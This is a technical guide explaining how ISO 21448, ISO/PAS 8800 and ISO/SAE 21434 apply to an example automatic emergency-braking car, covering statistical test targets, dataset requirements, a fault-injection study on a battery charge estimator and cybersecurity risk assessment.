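Even the shorter test often fails good cars. A car that brakes unnecessarily half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million hours without doing so. A car ten times better than the limit still fails about one time in four. After a failure, the carmaker can't just extend the test, because extra chances would also let more bad cars pass. It could decide beforehand to allow one unnecessary braking, but the test would then take 4.7 million hours.

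Lowering the confidence level saves time, and ISO sets no minimum. The example in the standard uses 67%, which would cut the test to 1.1 million hours, or three years. But a car exactly at the limit would then have a one-in-three chance of passing.

The calculation is only valid under these assumptions:

- The events are independent. In practice, 100 cars on the same few routes pass the same misleading signs over and over.
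- The test driving matches customers' driving in its mix of roads, weather and traffic.
- The camera, the network and the braking logic stay the same for the whole test. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that repeating full-scale road tests before every software update would probably be unaffordable.
- Testers notice every unneeded braking and classify it correctly.
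- The one-in-ten figure is right for this car. Putze and colleagues criticise ISO's example for taking such figures from field data, because they can depend on the system. A car that brakes for motorway signs will cause more collisions per braking than one that brakes for parked cars in town. If the true figure were three in ten, the 3 million hours would only show that there are fewer than three collisions in 10 million hours.
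- Nothing else uses up the same allowance. If the limit covers every rear-end collision that the system causes, the carmaker also has to count those caused by late, hard braking for real pedestrians. ISO's example leaves out this addition.

The one-in-ten figure is also uncertain. If it comes from a study with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the combined claim falls to 90%.

A team can save even more testing when it measures missed pedestrians, because the car can only miss a pedestrian who is there. Suppose the limit is one miss in 10 million hours, and a car needs to brake for a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. The system may then miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and about 3,000 encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A team could stage these encounters with dummies on a test track in a few months. But real pedestrians vary far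 more than dummies, so the team would also have to argue that its 3,000 encounters resemble the ones on the road.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, including this kind of decomposition, and concluded that none can fully replace it. Replaying old recordings through new software works only if the sensors haven't changed. Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a starting belief about the failure rate, can give smaller targets, but sometimes only because of the starting belief chosen. Switching from a flat starting belief to another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, cuts the 3 million hours to 1.9 million without any new evidence about the car. The method can also include experience from earlier car models, but there is no accepted way to decide how much it should count.

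### What the scenario standards add

Two other ISO standards help carmakers organise their tests. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets requirements for describing an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system should work. Two companies can use it to describe "light rain on a rural road" in the same terms, but it doesn't cover test procedures or how a car should monitor those conditions.

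ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), gives guidance on choosing and running scenarios for automated driving on limited-access highways. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) explains that the standard builds critical scenarios by combining risk factors in perception, planning and control. In one group of 24 scenarios, other traffic disturbs the car, for example because a vehicle ahead is slower than could reasonably be expected. These scenarios assume that everyone drives reasonably, so nobody reverses or makes a U-turn on the highway.

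Neither ISO 34502 nor ISO 34503 is the main standard for the argument about functional insufficiencies. ISO 34502 offers guidance, ISO 34503 standardises descriptions, and ISO 21448 mentions ISO 34502 only in its bibliography. Both were written for automated driving systems, and ISO 34502 doesn't cover towns, where most pedestrians are. The maker of the braking car can use their methods, but it can't treat the 24 scenarios as a complete test.

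Scenario tests are also hard to convert into a rate of harm. The carmaker has to know how often each scenario occurs and whether its scenarios cover enough of real traffic, and Betschinske and colleagues found no specific coverage thresholds in the literature. Results also don't always change smoothly between tested values, though engineers tend to assume they do. A car that stops for a pedestrian at 40 and 60 km/h may still fail to stop at 50.

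*When and How Severely* (2026) shows how scenario results can support an ISO 21448 argument. It tests a learned driving model with noisy sensor data and requires, for each scenario, that the noise stay below a scenario-specific limit and that severe failures stay within a fixed budget. A single noise limit for all six scenarios would have been too strict for four of them. The severity condition matters because two kinds of disturbance can push the car off its path by the same average distance while one causes dangerous errors far more often.

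### What one failure does to the evidence

A carmaker that collects millions of hours of data may still have recorded too little about each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much this matters. Their example is a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. Like the braking system, it can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should.

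The study is mathematical and doesn't use data from real cars. An assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions, and states a few other beliefs that the evidence supports. Four theorems give the lowest confidence in the monitor that is consistent with those beliefs and the test record. Two apply when the log records only that a failure happened, and two when it also records the kind of failure.

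While the monitor has no failures, all four give the same result. They differ if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, which is enough for 95% confidence in some limit on its failure rate. The table shows how many more correct decisions it then needs to restore that confidence. The last column assumes 100 cars, each driving 10 hours a day and making ten decisions a second.

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions | Driving time |
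|---|---|---|
| A failure happened, but not which kind | About 10 billion | 9 months |
| The kind of failure, and that each kind has at least some tiny probability | About 10 trillion | 760 years |
| The kind of failure, and only that the two kinds together have some tiny probability | No number is enough | – |

The assessor with the poorest data ends up the most optimistic. If a good monitor might never intervene without need, a single unneeded intervention is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good, but an assessor who doesn't know the kind of failure can't take that into account. The last row describes the most sceptical belief that fits the evidence, so a monitor with one failure isn't necessarily bad. The assessor needs better evidence about each kind of failure, and more driving won't replace it.

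Salako and Muhammad also examined the assumption that decisions are independent. When the assessor had some doubt about it, confidence rose with the first failure-free decisions but later fell, eventually towards zero. A bad system can work for a long time without failing if conditions stay easy, so the assessor may begin to attribute a very long failure-free record to easy driving conditions.

The braking car's log should therefore record the kind of failure, the software version and the driving conditions. It should also keep enough sensor data to work out what would have happened without the braking, because a safe outcome doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. If old logs don't record the kind of failure, the assessor can run the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest result. The figures don't transfer to a real car, because they are illustrative, count decisions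 instead of collisions, and assume that testers label every failure correctly.

### Can anyone show that unknown scenarios are rare?

Critics of this approach argue that there may be too many unseen dangerous scenarios to find, and that they may be too rare to measure. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that even simple environments contain conditions that developers overlook. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the hazards as heavy-tailed, meaning rare events together make up much of the risk, and warns that substantial risk may remain after release.

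Suppose 10,000 different unusual scenes each make the car brake unnecessarily once every 10 billion hours. Together they cause one unnecessary braking per million hours, which is the whole allowance in the example. Finding and fixing one of these cases removes a ten-thousandth of the unnecessary braking.

The driving test partly answers the objection because it counts unneeded braking whatever the cause, so testers can measure the combined effect of the 10,000 scenes without knowing about them. But the length of the test limits how low a rate it can show, so the objection is much stronger for a driverless car that must almost never kill anyone than for a driver assistance function allowed one unneeded braking per million hours.

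Statisticians can also estimate how much remains unseen with the Good–Turing method, which counts the types of situation that have appeared exactly once. If 200 of 10,000 recorded encounters were each the only one of their type, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 2%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that have appeared too few times for reliable performance. These estimates depend on how finely the team divides encounters into types, and they don't show how many of the new types are dangerous. They are good for deciding whether to collect more data, but are weak evidence that a car is ready for release.

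Koopman and Wagner accept much of the objection. They don't expect conclusive evidence before release, and propose basing the decision on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback from the field and a strong safety culture. The feedback would arrive quickly, because a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year cover 3 million hours in less than three days. But if those cars brake unnecessarily exactly as often as the limit allows, they will also cause 40 collisions in the first year, involving people who never agreed to take part in a test.

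A carmaker can avoid some of this harm by first running the new software in customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes, which engineers call shadow mode. With 10,000 cars, the carmaker would collect 3 million hours of driving in nine months. The cars need the same camera in the same position. Missed pedestrians are also harder to find in shadow mode, because the software doesn't log people it hasn't detected. But shadow mode makes the target for unneeded braking realistic, and a carmaker that releases a system without using it first should have to explain why.

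### The next edition

ISO began revising the standard on 14 October 2025. It started a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026, according to its project entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The wording of the scope has not changed since 2022.

Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. They suggest defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard simply as a potential source of harm. It is too early to know whether the committee will adopt this, because a working draft still has to go through committee and national votes. A project that starts now should therefore use the 2022 edition and write its own definition of hazardous behaviour.

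## Argue that the learned component is safe enough: ISO/PAS 8800

Suppose tests under ISO 21448 show that the braking car misses children at dusk. The carmaker still has to work out which images the network needs, how good the labels have to be, and how to show that retraining fixed this weakness without creating another. ISO/PAS 8800 covers that work. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. A company that follows it has to argue that the AI system (the trained model and the software around it) meets the safety requirements that follow from the design of the rest of the car.

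### What it takes from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the older division between malfunctions and insufficiencies. It tailors ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover insufficiencies. ISO's August 2024 draft named the parts of ISO 26262 on system development, software and supporting processes, while the published text refers to the whole series. ISO/PAS 8800 also adds a model of how errors arise in AI, a lifecycle, and clauses on deriving requirements, managing data and monitoring cars in use.

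ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out hazard analysis, which ISO assigns to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083. The people responsible for the whole car therefore decide how dangerous a missed pedestrian is, and they pass that judgement, along with any ASIL, to the team that trains the pedestrian detector.

ISO illustrates the difference in scope with an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the controller, but ISO 21448 doesn't, because it applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. Suppose the controller learned from data recorded in mild weather, and on a freezing morning it delivers far more power than the driver asked for. Nothing is broken, and of the three standards, only ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the gap in the training data.

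The hazard analysis for this controller is awkward because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves it to the vehicle-level standards, but ISO 21448 doesn't apply and ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers can still reuse the ISO 26262 result, because the severity of unwanted acceleration doesn't depend on its cause. They should record the reuse, or a later reader may assume that the analysis covered only broken parts.

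### From root cause to hazard

Clause 6 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a cause-and-effect chain for AI errors, with classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes a similar chain in detail. Applied to the child at dusk, it looks like this:

| Link | In the braking car | What could break the chain here |
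|---|---|---|
| Root cause | The training set contains few children at dusk | Requirements on the dataset |
| Insufficiency | The network relies on height and contrast, which these children lack | Different training methods or a different network |
| Triggering condition | A child in a dark coat steps into the road at dusk | Restricting when the system operates |
| Error | The network misses the child in several images | A second detector that works differently |
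| Failure of the AI system | The software that tracks pedestrians between images can't bridge the gap | Better tracking or plausibility checks |
| Hazard | The car doesn't brake | Another sensor, or the driver |

The chain separates an error from a failure. If the network misses the child in one image and the tracking software fills the gap, the network has made an error, but the AI system has not failed. Engineers can also follow the chain forward from a suspected weakness in the data to its possible effects, or back from a failed test to its cause.

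Burton's chain is narrower than ISO/PAS 8800 because it leaves hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the model to functional safety.

### The method

The work runs roughly in this order, although teams repeat most of it several times:

1. Receive the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis assigns to the AI system.
2. Refine them into measurable requirements on the ML component, and define the inputs it has to handle (clause 9).
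3. Specify, collect, label and check the datasets (clause 11).
4. Choose architectural and development measures (clause 10). The draft's annex lists redundancy, ways to handle images unlike the training data, and calibration of the model's confidence, among others.
5. Test the ML component, then the AI system, then the AI system inside the car (clause 12).
6. Analyse the errors that testing or other analysis reveals, and trace them to their root causes (clause 13).
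7. Build the assurance argument from the evidence, and judge whether it holds (clause 8).
8. Monitor the cars in use, and retrain the model if the risk turns out to be too high (clause 14). As Abbaspour and colleagues note, a modified AI system needs approval again before it goes back into operation.

Clause 7 covers the management of these activities. Clause 15 covers confidence in the development tools, which matters because an error in a training library can make a network faulty even if the carmaker's own code hasn't changed.

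If the network can't meet its requirement, the lifecycle also lets the carmaker return the problem to the vehicle level and add a sensor, or restrict the system to daylight. Without that option, the AI team would be under pressure to weaken its tests.

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, count 49 mandatory requirements in clauses 7 to 15 of ISO/PAS 8800. Each clause ends with a list of documents the company must produce.

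### One requirement, from the car to the dataset

With the invented figures used for ISO 21448, the braking car must not fail to brake in time for more than one in 1,000 pedestrians in its path. The next step is to turn this limit into a requirement on the network.

"Detect pedestrians" is too vague. Burton points out that it doesn't define a pedestrian, the distance, how much of the body an obstacle may hide, or how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. Burton therefore writes the requirement as a contract:

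for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *M* is the ML system, *A* is a set of assumptions about the situation, and *G* is what the system guarantees when they hold. For the braking car, the contract could be:

- **Assumptions:** the car travels at up to 50 km/h by day or under street lights, and at least 30% of the pedestrian is visible.
- **Guarantee:** the network detects the pedestrian in at least three of the last five images before the car has to brake.

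Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so the carmaker needs a permitted failure rate for the network. Suppose it allocates half of the overall limit of one failure in 1,000 approaches to the network and keeps the rest for all other causes, such as wrong distance estimates and slippery roads. The network may then break the guarantee in at most one approach in 2,000.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken the vehicle's risk limit down into targets for the AI component. The paper finds that nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions. Emergency braking is simpler, but the even split is still a guess until test results show where the failures come from.

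The requirement counts approaches rather than images because misses cluster on particular pedestrians. If misses were random, a network that missed a pedestrian in 3.7% of images would break the guarantee in about one in 2,000 approaches. A network that failed to detect 3.7% of pedestrians in every image, but always detected the others, would have the same score per image and break the guarantee in one in 27 approaches.

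| Level | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Fails to brake in time for at most one in 1,000 pedestrians | Tests of the whole car under ISO 21448 |
| Network | Breaks the guarantee in at most one approach in 2,000 | 6,000 test approaches without a failure (95% confidence), plus targeted tests of known weaknesses |
| Test dataset | At least 6,000 approaches with different pedestrians, in the same mix of conditions as real driving, and none from a street or drive in the training data | Comparison of locations and recording dates, and a second check of the labels |
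| Training dataset | At least 2,000 different children, half of them at dusk or under street lights | Counts from the image records, and a retraining experiment in which further images of children no longer reduce misses |

Burton expects that a measured failure rate typically won't be enough, and adds evidence about the model's weaknesses and how well the safety measures work. For the braking car, the team could vary the size and contrast of a pedestrian to see when detection fails. It could also check whether the network's confidence scores are accurate. About 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. If the car has a system that warns of unfamiliar images, the team needs to test that separately.

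The same network also has to avoid causing unnecessary braking. Lowering the score at which it reports a pedestrian reduces misses but produces more false detections, so the team has to test both requirements with the same settings.

Abbaspour and colleagues published a longer derivation for their hands-off driving function. They start from the requirement that the car use diverse sensing to confirm that it is on a suitable road, and end with nine measurable requirements. One is that at least 99% of classifications be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is that the system produce a new confidence score at least five times a second. If every score counts as a classification, five a second gives 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The ten-hour limit is 1,800 times stricter, so the 99% requirement is superfluous. They present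 the example as a proof of concept. It shows how to get from a safety goal to numbers, and also that the numbers should be checked for consistency.

### When a dataset is good enough

ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate lifecycle for datasets, covering requirements, design, collection, checking and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine safety properties from the standard. The questions in the table apply these properties to the pedestrian images.

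| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many labels are wrong? |
| Completeness | Are all the relevant people, places and lighting conditions there? |
| Correctness | Do simulated pedestrians look as they would to the real camera? |
| Independence | Do the test images come from different places and drives than the training images? |
| Integrity | Has storage or processing damaged any data? |
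| Representativeness | Does the mix of images match real driving? |
| Temporality | Are the images still typical, for example of how people use electric scooters? |
| Traceability | Can the team reconstruct which images trained which version? |
| Verifiability | Can somebody else check all this objectively? |

Whether the network passes can depend on how well the test data represent real operation. Suppose the network breaks the guarantee in one approach in 5,000 by day and one in 400 at night. If 10% of the test approaches are at night, the measured rate is about one in 2,300, which meets the target. If 30% of real approaches are at night, the true rate is about one in 1,100. Burton notes that nobody can describe the real distribution perfectly, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

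Test results give weaker evidence about small groups. If 5% of the 6,000 test approaches involve children and the network fails in none of those 300, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it fails for fewer than one child in 100. Showing a failure rate below one in 2,000 would take 6,000 approaches with children, all without a failure.

Labeling errors also limit the test result. If the people who label the images overlook one pedestrian in 500, the test can't support a claim that the network misses only one in 2,000, and the network probably misses the same pedestrians they do. Staged approaches to a dummy pedestrian avoid this problem because the team knows where it put the dummy.

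Training and test sets can easily lose their independence, for example when a team splits consecutive video images between them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from Qualcomm, describes a study of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets include the same locations. Systems that draw road maps from sensor data performed much worse once the researchers separated the locations. The Qualcomm team also looked for published evidence of independence in nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset and found none. A supplier's good score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a safety argument.

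The paper's sample requirements are less convincing. One requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled, but 10,000 labelled pictures of empty roads would meet it. Another allows an obstacle to hide at most 70% of a pedestrian. A dataset with no partly hidden pedestrians would meet that requirement, which would also exclude a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car, even if an approaching car has to brake for that child. Such checks verify that a dataset matches its specification. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires validation, showing that the dataset suits its purpose.

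### A battery charge estimator

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) tests the division between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 on a neural network that estimates the remaining charge in an electric car's battery. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging. In the worst case, the battery overheats and releases gas into the passenger compartment. The researchers left out ISO 21448 because the estimator, like the engine controller, doesn't use complex sensors such as cameras.

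ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover different components. ISO 26262 covers the complete function, everything without AI, and the ordinary software inside the AI system, such as the code that prepares the inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system as a whole. In a car with automatic braking, the code that crops the camera image would fall under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. A change in the inputs to the ordinary software can still affect the model. For example, if the preparation code scales battery data to the range found in the training data, an unusually cold battery can produce values the model has never seen, even though the code works as specified.

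A simple monitor without AI runs alongside the network. It reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that would lead to overheating. As in other designs with a conventional supervisor, the strict safety requirements apply to the monitor rather than the network. Skoglund and colleagues stress that this works only if the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. They assign three tasks to the AI side: detecting abnormal behaviour during operation, comparing outputs with expected ones on test patterns, and handling out-of-range inputs.

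The experiment concerns the second task. The researchers took a published network that makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. It was trained on six discharge cycles, and they tested it on data recorded at 25°C. In each run, they held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and compared the estimates with those from undamaged data. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 runs. They skipped the first two bits because faults there might have crashed the program instead of changing the estimate.

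Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. For bits stuck at 1, the largest errors appeared at different stages of the discharge:

| Input | Bit | Charge level with the largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44% |
| Current | 12 | Above about 72.6% |
| Temperature | 12 | Below about 32.9% |

Much of the pattern follows from how computers store numbers. The inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1, and bits 2 to 12 set the power of two. If the value is between 0.5 and 1, forcing bit 12 to 1 doubles it, so 0.9 becomes 1.8. If it is between 0.25 and 0.5, forcing bit 11 to 1 quadruples it, so 0.4 becomes 1.6. The voltage starts near 1 and drops below 0.5 during the discharge, so a fault in bit 11 has no effect until then. The temperature stays near 1, so only bit 12 matters for it.

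Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults changed the network's estimates least. Engineers therefore can't judge how dangerous a fault is by looking only at the damaged input.

A simple range check would catch some of these faults, because inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 can't have values of 1.6 or 1.8. A bit stuck at 0 is harder to catch. Forcing bit 10 to 0 turns 0.8 into 0.05, which is within the range, so only a comparison with earlier readings or another sensor would reveal the fault.

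The results support the claim that one stuck bit can badly distort the estimate, which is a good reason to have a monitor. They don't show whether the monitor works, because the researchers left testing it to future work. The monitor also reads the voltage, the input whose faults did the most damage. If one faulty sensor supplies both the network and the monitor, it could cause errors in both.

The error measures also don't distinguish estimates that are too low from those that are too high, although the most severe hazard comes from low ones. They compare damaged estimates with undamaged ones, not with the battery's true charge, so they don't show how accurate the network is. The test used only discharge cycles, although overcharging happens during charging. The researchers consider the results illustrative for charging too.

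Stuck bits are malfunctions, so the experiment mostly tests the part of ISO/PAS 8800 that comes from ISO 26262. Skoglund and colleagues name the quality of the training data and its validity over time as the concerns specific to AI, but they do not test either. The study is a useful template for dividing the work, but the argument about training data, which is the harder half, is still missing.

### AMLAS and the SC 42 documents

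AMLAS, the University of York method that Borg and colleagues used for SMIRK, covers many of the same topics as ISO/PAS 8800. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. For each stage, it provides an argument pattern that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example argument in an annex, but it consists mainly of requirements that a company has to meet.

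AMLAS also works outside the car industry, because it starts from whatever safety requirements the surrounding system supplies. Its main limit, noted in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), is that it focuses on development, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 has a full clause on operation. A carmaker with an AMLAS argument like SMIRK's would still need field monitoring, rules for retraining and confidence in its development tools. Neither AMLAS nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a maximum miss rate.

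Teams can use standards from SC 42, the general AI committee, for the evidence. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Part 2 defines measures, and Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a Technical Report that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for additional guidance, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove that small changes to an input don't change the output. ISO also points to ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias.

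These documents support the argument but don't cover all of it. A team can use ISO/IEC 5259 to help measure what share of its labels is wrong, but not to establish that one overlooked pedestrian in 500 is too many. That limit comes from the car's safety requirement, and ISO/PAS 8800 is the document that requires a traceable link between the requirement and the label error rate.

### Goals without thresholds

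Hodge and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what a company must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. One carmaker could accept one missed pedestrian per 100 approaches and another carmaker one per 10,000, and both could claim conformity if their arguments were coherent.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains that detailed requirements are not possible because AI applications and their safety requirements vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The document therefore concentrates on principles for an argument specific to each project.

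The first reason is a good one for leaving out thresholds. An engine controller has no miss rate, and even two braking systems can need different miss-rate thresholds if only one has a radar, as with SMIRK and the example car.

The speed at which AI techniques change is a better reason for ISO/PAS 8800 to leave out specific methods than the variety of systems it covers. A technique that is highly recommended today may be obsolete in three years. ISO 26262 also covers varied systems, from brake lights to steering, and still recommends specific techniques for each ASIL. ISO/PAS 8800 could similarly require every image-based detector to have test data from places absent from the training data, separate results for each group of people, and a stated confidence level. Until the methods settle, an assessor has to judge the safety argument itself, and a carmaker should write its own thresholds into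 its contracts with suppliers.

Companies have made little organised use of ISO/PAS 8800. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve people from industry and research, and found that some knew it well but that few formal processes existed for conforming to it. This may be partly because no law requires it. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common the problem is, but the finding is plausible for a document that was less than two years old at the time.

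ISO/PAS 8800 also has gaps for language models. It concentrates on established kinds of machine learning, and Abbaspour and colleagues say its data clause applies to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers use to shape how language models respond. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what people intend, and judges the proposed solutions incomplete for language models in vehicles. A carmaker that buys a language model often can't inspect its training data, so it would have to get much of the evidence from the model's developer.

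### The full standard

ISO is now turning ISO/PAS 8800 into a full International Standard. It marked the 2024 edition for revision on 10 February 2026. The committee first considered another Publicly Available Specification, in two parts, but dropped that plan; ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* records that work on the second part ended on 16 March. On 7 October the committee registered two new projects as International Standards: ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

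The new structure could address part of the criticism, because Part 2 will contain requirements for any AI technology and later parts can add detailed ones for individual technologies such as machine learning. ISO has not registered the later parts yet, so the specific methods that critics want are probably years away.

The scope of the 2024 edition covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, while the new projects refer only to "AI errors". If the committee defines that term narrowly, a memory fault that changes the network's stored values could fall under ISO 26262 alone. Both projects are at the earliest stage after registration, so a carmaker starting now should use the 2024 edition and check the definition of "AI error" when a draft of Part 1 appears.

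## Assign attacks and misuse

Harm that people cause needs its own entries in the hazard list because people adapt, unlike hazards such as low sun. An attacker can search for the one angle at which a network fails, and can try another method once the carmaker has fixed the first. Drivers adapt too, usually without meaning any harm. The better the emergency braking works, the more tempting it is for them to look at a phone. The standard that covers each entry depends on what the person was trying to do.

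| Case | Example | Owning standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Someone feeds forged images to the network | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Foreseeable misuse | A driver relies on the braking system and reads messages | ISO 21448 |
| Feature abuse | A driver switches on a hands-off motorway function and climbs into the back seat to film a video | None of the standards described so far |

ISO excludes feature abuse from ISO 21448 and defines it as deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Such abuse can still be easy to foresee. For example, if a motorway assistant uses a sensor in the steering wheel to check that the driver is holding it, some drivers will hang a weight on the wheel to fool the sensor. A carmaker could leave this out of the ISO 21448 analysis because it is deliberate and clearly violates the intended use.

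ISO/SAE 21434 may cover the weight instead. That standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions and doesn't require malice. Its clause 4 describes adversaries with malicious intent, but it is only informational, so the definition should take precedence. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, also count owners as possible attackers, because an owner who disables a safety monitor can endanger other people. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists a similar threat, using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor.

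A driver who sits in the back seat hasn't tampered with the car, so ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't cover this misuse. The carmaker should still list the case, marked "no owning standard", because a check that someone is in the driver's seat would be inexpensive.

### From assets to risk treatment

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from concept to decommissioning. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). For the braking car, it could run like this:

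1. Identify the assets and the properties worth protecting, such as the integrity of the network's stored values.
2. Describe how someone could compromise them. An attacker might replace the network with an altered one.
3. Rate the impact from negligible to severe, in terms of safety, money, operation and privacy. A car that ignores pedestrians has a severe safety impact.
4. Work out the attack paths. The attacker could steal the key that signs software updates, or use a debug port that developers left open.
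5. Rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same result, the standard suggests using the easiest.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

Seven of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four targeted a cryptographic computation. A team with little time should therefore look for access mechanisms left open by mistake before it considers attacks on the encryption.

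*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists contracts and insurance as ways to share a risk. Insurance pays for an injury but doesn't prevent it, so sharing the risk is, by itself, a poor reason to close an entry about harm to pedestrians. The TARA feeds into a cybersecurity case, the security counterpart of a safety case.

### A condition of vehicle approval

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 is binding where countries apply it. VicOne, a security vendor, says in *UN R155 compliance* that the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

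The carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and treat cyber risks. The certificate lasts three years at most. The carmaker then applies for approval of each vehicle type. The authority must refuse approval unless the carmaker has carried out an exhaustive risk assessment, protected the car against the risks it found, and tested those protections sufficiently. The authority also tests a sample of the protections, with a focus on high risks. After approval, the carmaker must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

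Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains. The camera's supplier can't get it for the camera, so the carmaker has to pass the security requirements on to the supplier, for example through contracts.

The regulation doesn't require anyone to follow ISO/SAE 21434. A footnote mentions the standard as an example of what assessors should know. Carmakers widely use it to comply, but the authority still judges the vehicle against the regulation.

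Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every carmaker must consider, including swapping sensors and manipulating the information they collect. The list doesn't mention training data or images designed to fool a neural network, but carmakers must still analyse these because UNECE also requires them to consider "any other relevant risk".

### Why safety and security ratings don't combine

The safety and security teams can share their judgement of how severe the harm would be. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that the security team has to derive its safety impact rating from Part 3 of ISO 26262. The teams can't share the other ratings, because exposure describes ordinary driving and feasibility describes how easily someone can carry out an attack.

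Unneeded braking on the motorway was rated ASIL C rather than D because other vehicles follow closely for less than 10% of driving time. An attacker who controls the brakes remotely can wait until a motorcyclist is close behind, so the rarity of close following doesn't protect against such an attack.

Redundancy has the same weakness. If two independent controllers each fail at random once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But an attacker who can break into one can probably break into a second, identical one. Breier and Hou cite an attack on lockstep microcontrollers, which run the same program on two cores and compare the results. The chips were certified to ASIL D but were still susceptible to fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage pulse. The cheapest equipment for such attacks costs tens of dollars.

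The feasibility of an attack can also change suddenly. One example method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates feasibility by adding up points for five factors, and a low total means an easy attack. Suppose someone wants to design a sticker that, when placed on the back of a lorry, makes the braking network detect a pedestrian. The points come from the standard's scale, but the levels chosen for this attack are illustrative.

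| Factor | First attacker | After someone publishes the design |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months (17) | Up to a day (0) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Layman (0) |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted (3) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, using the attacker's own lorry (0) | Unlimited (0) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 26, very low feasibility | 0, high feasibility |

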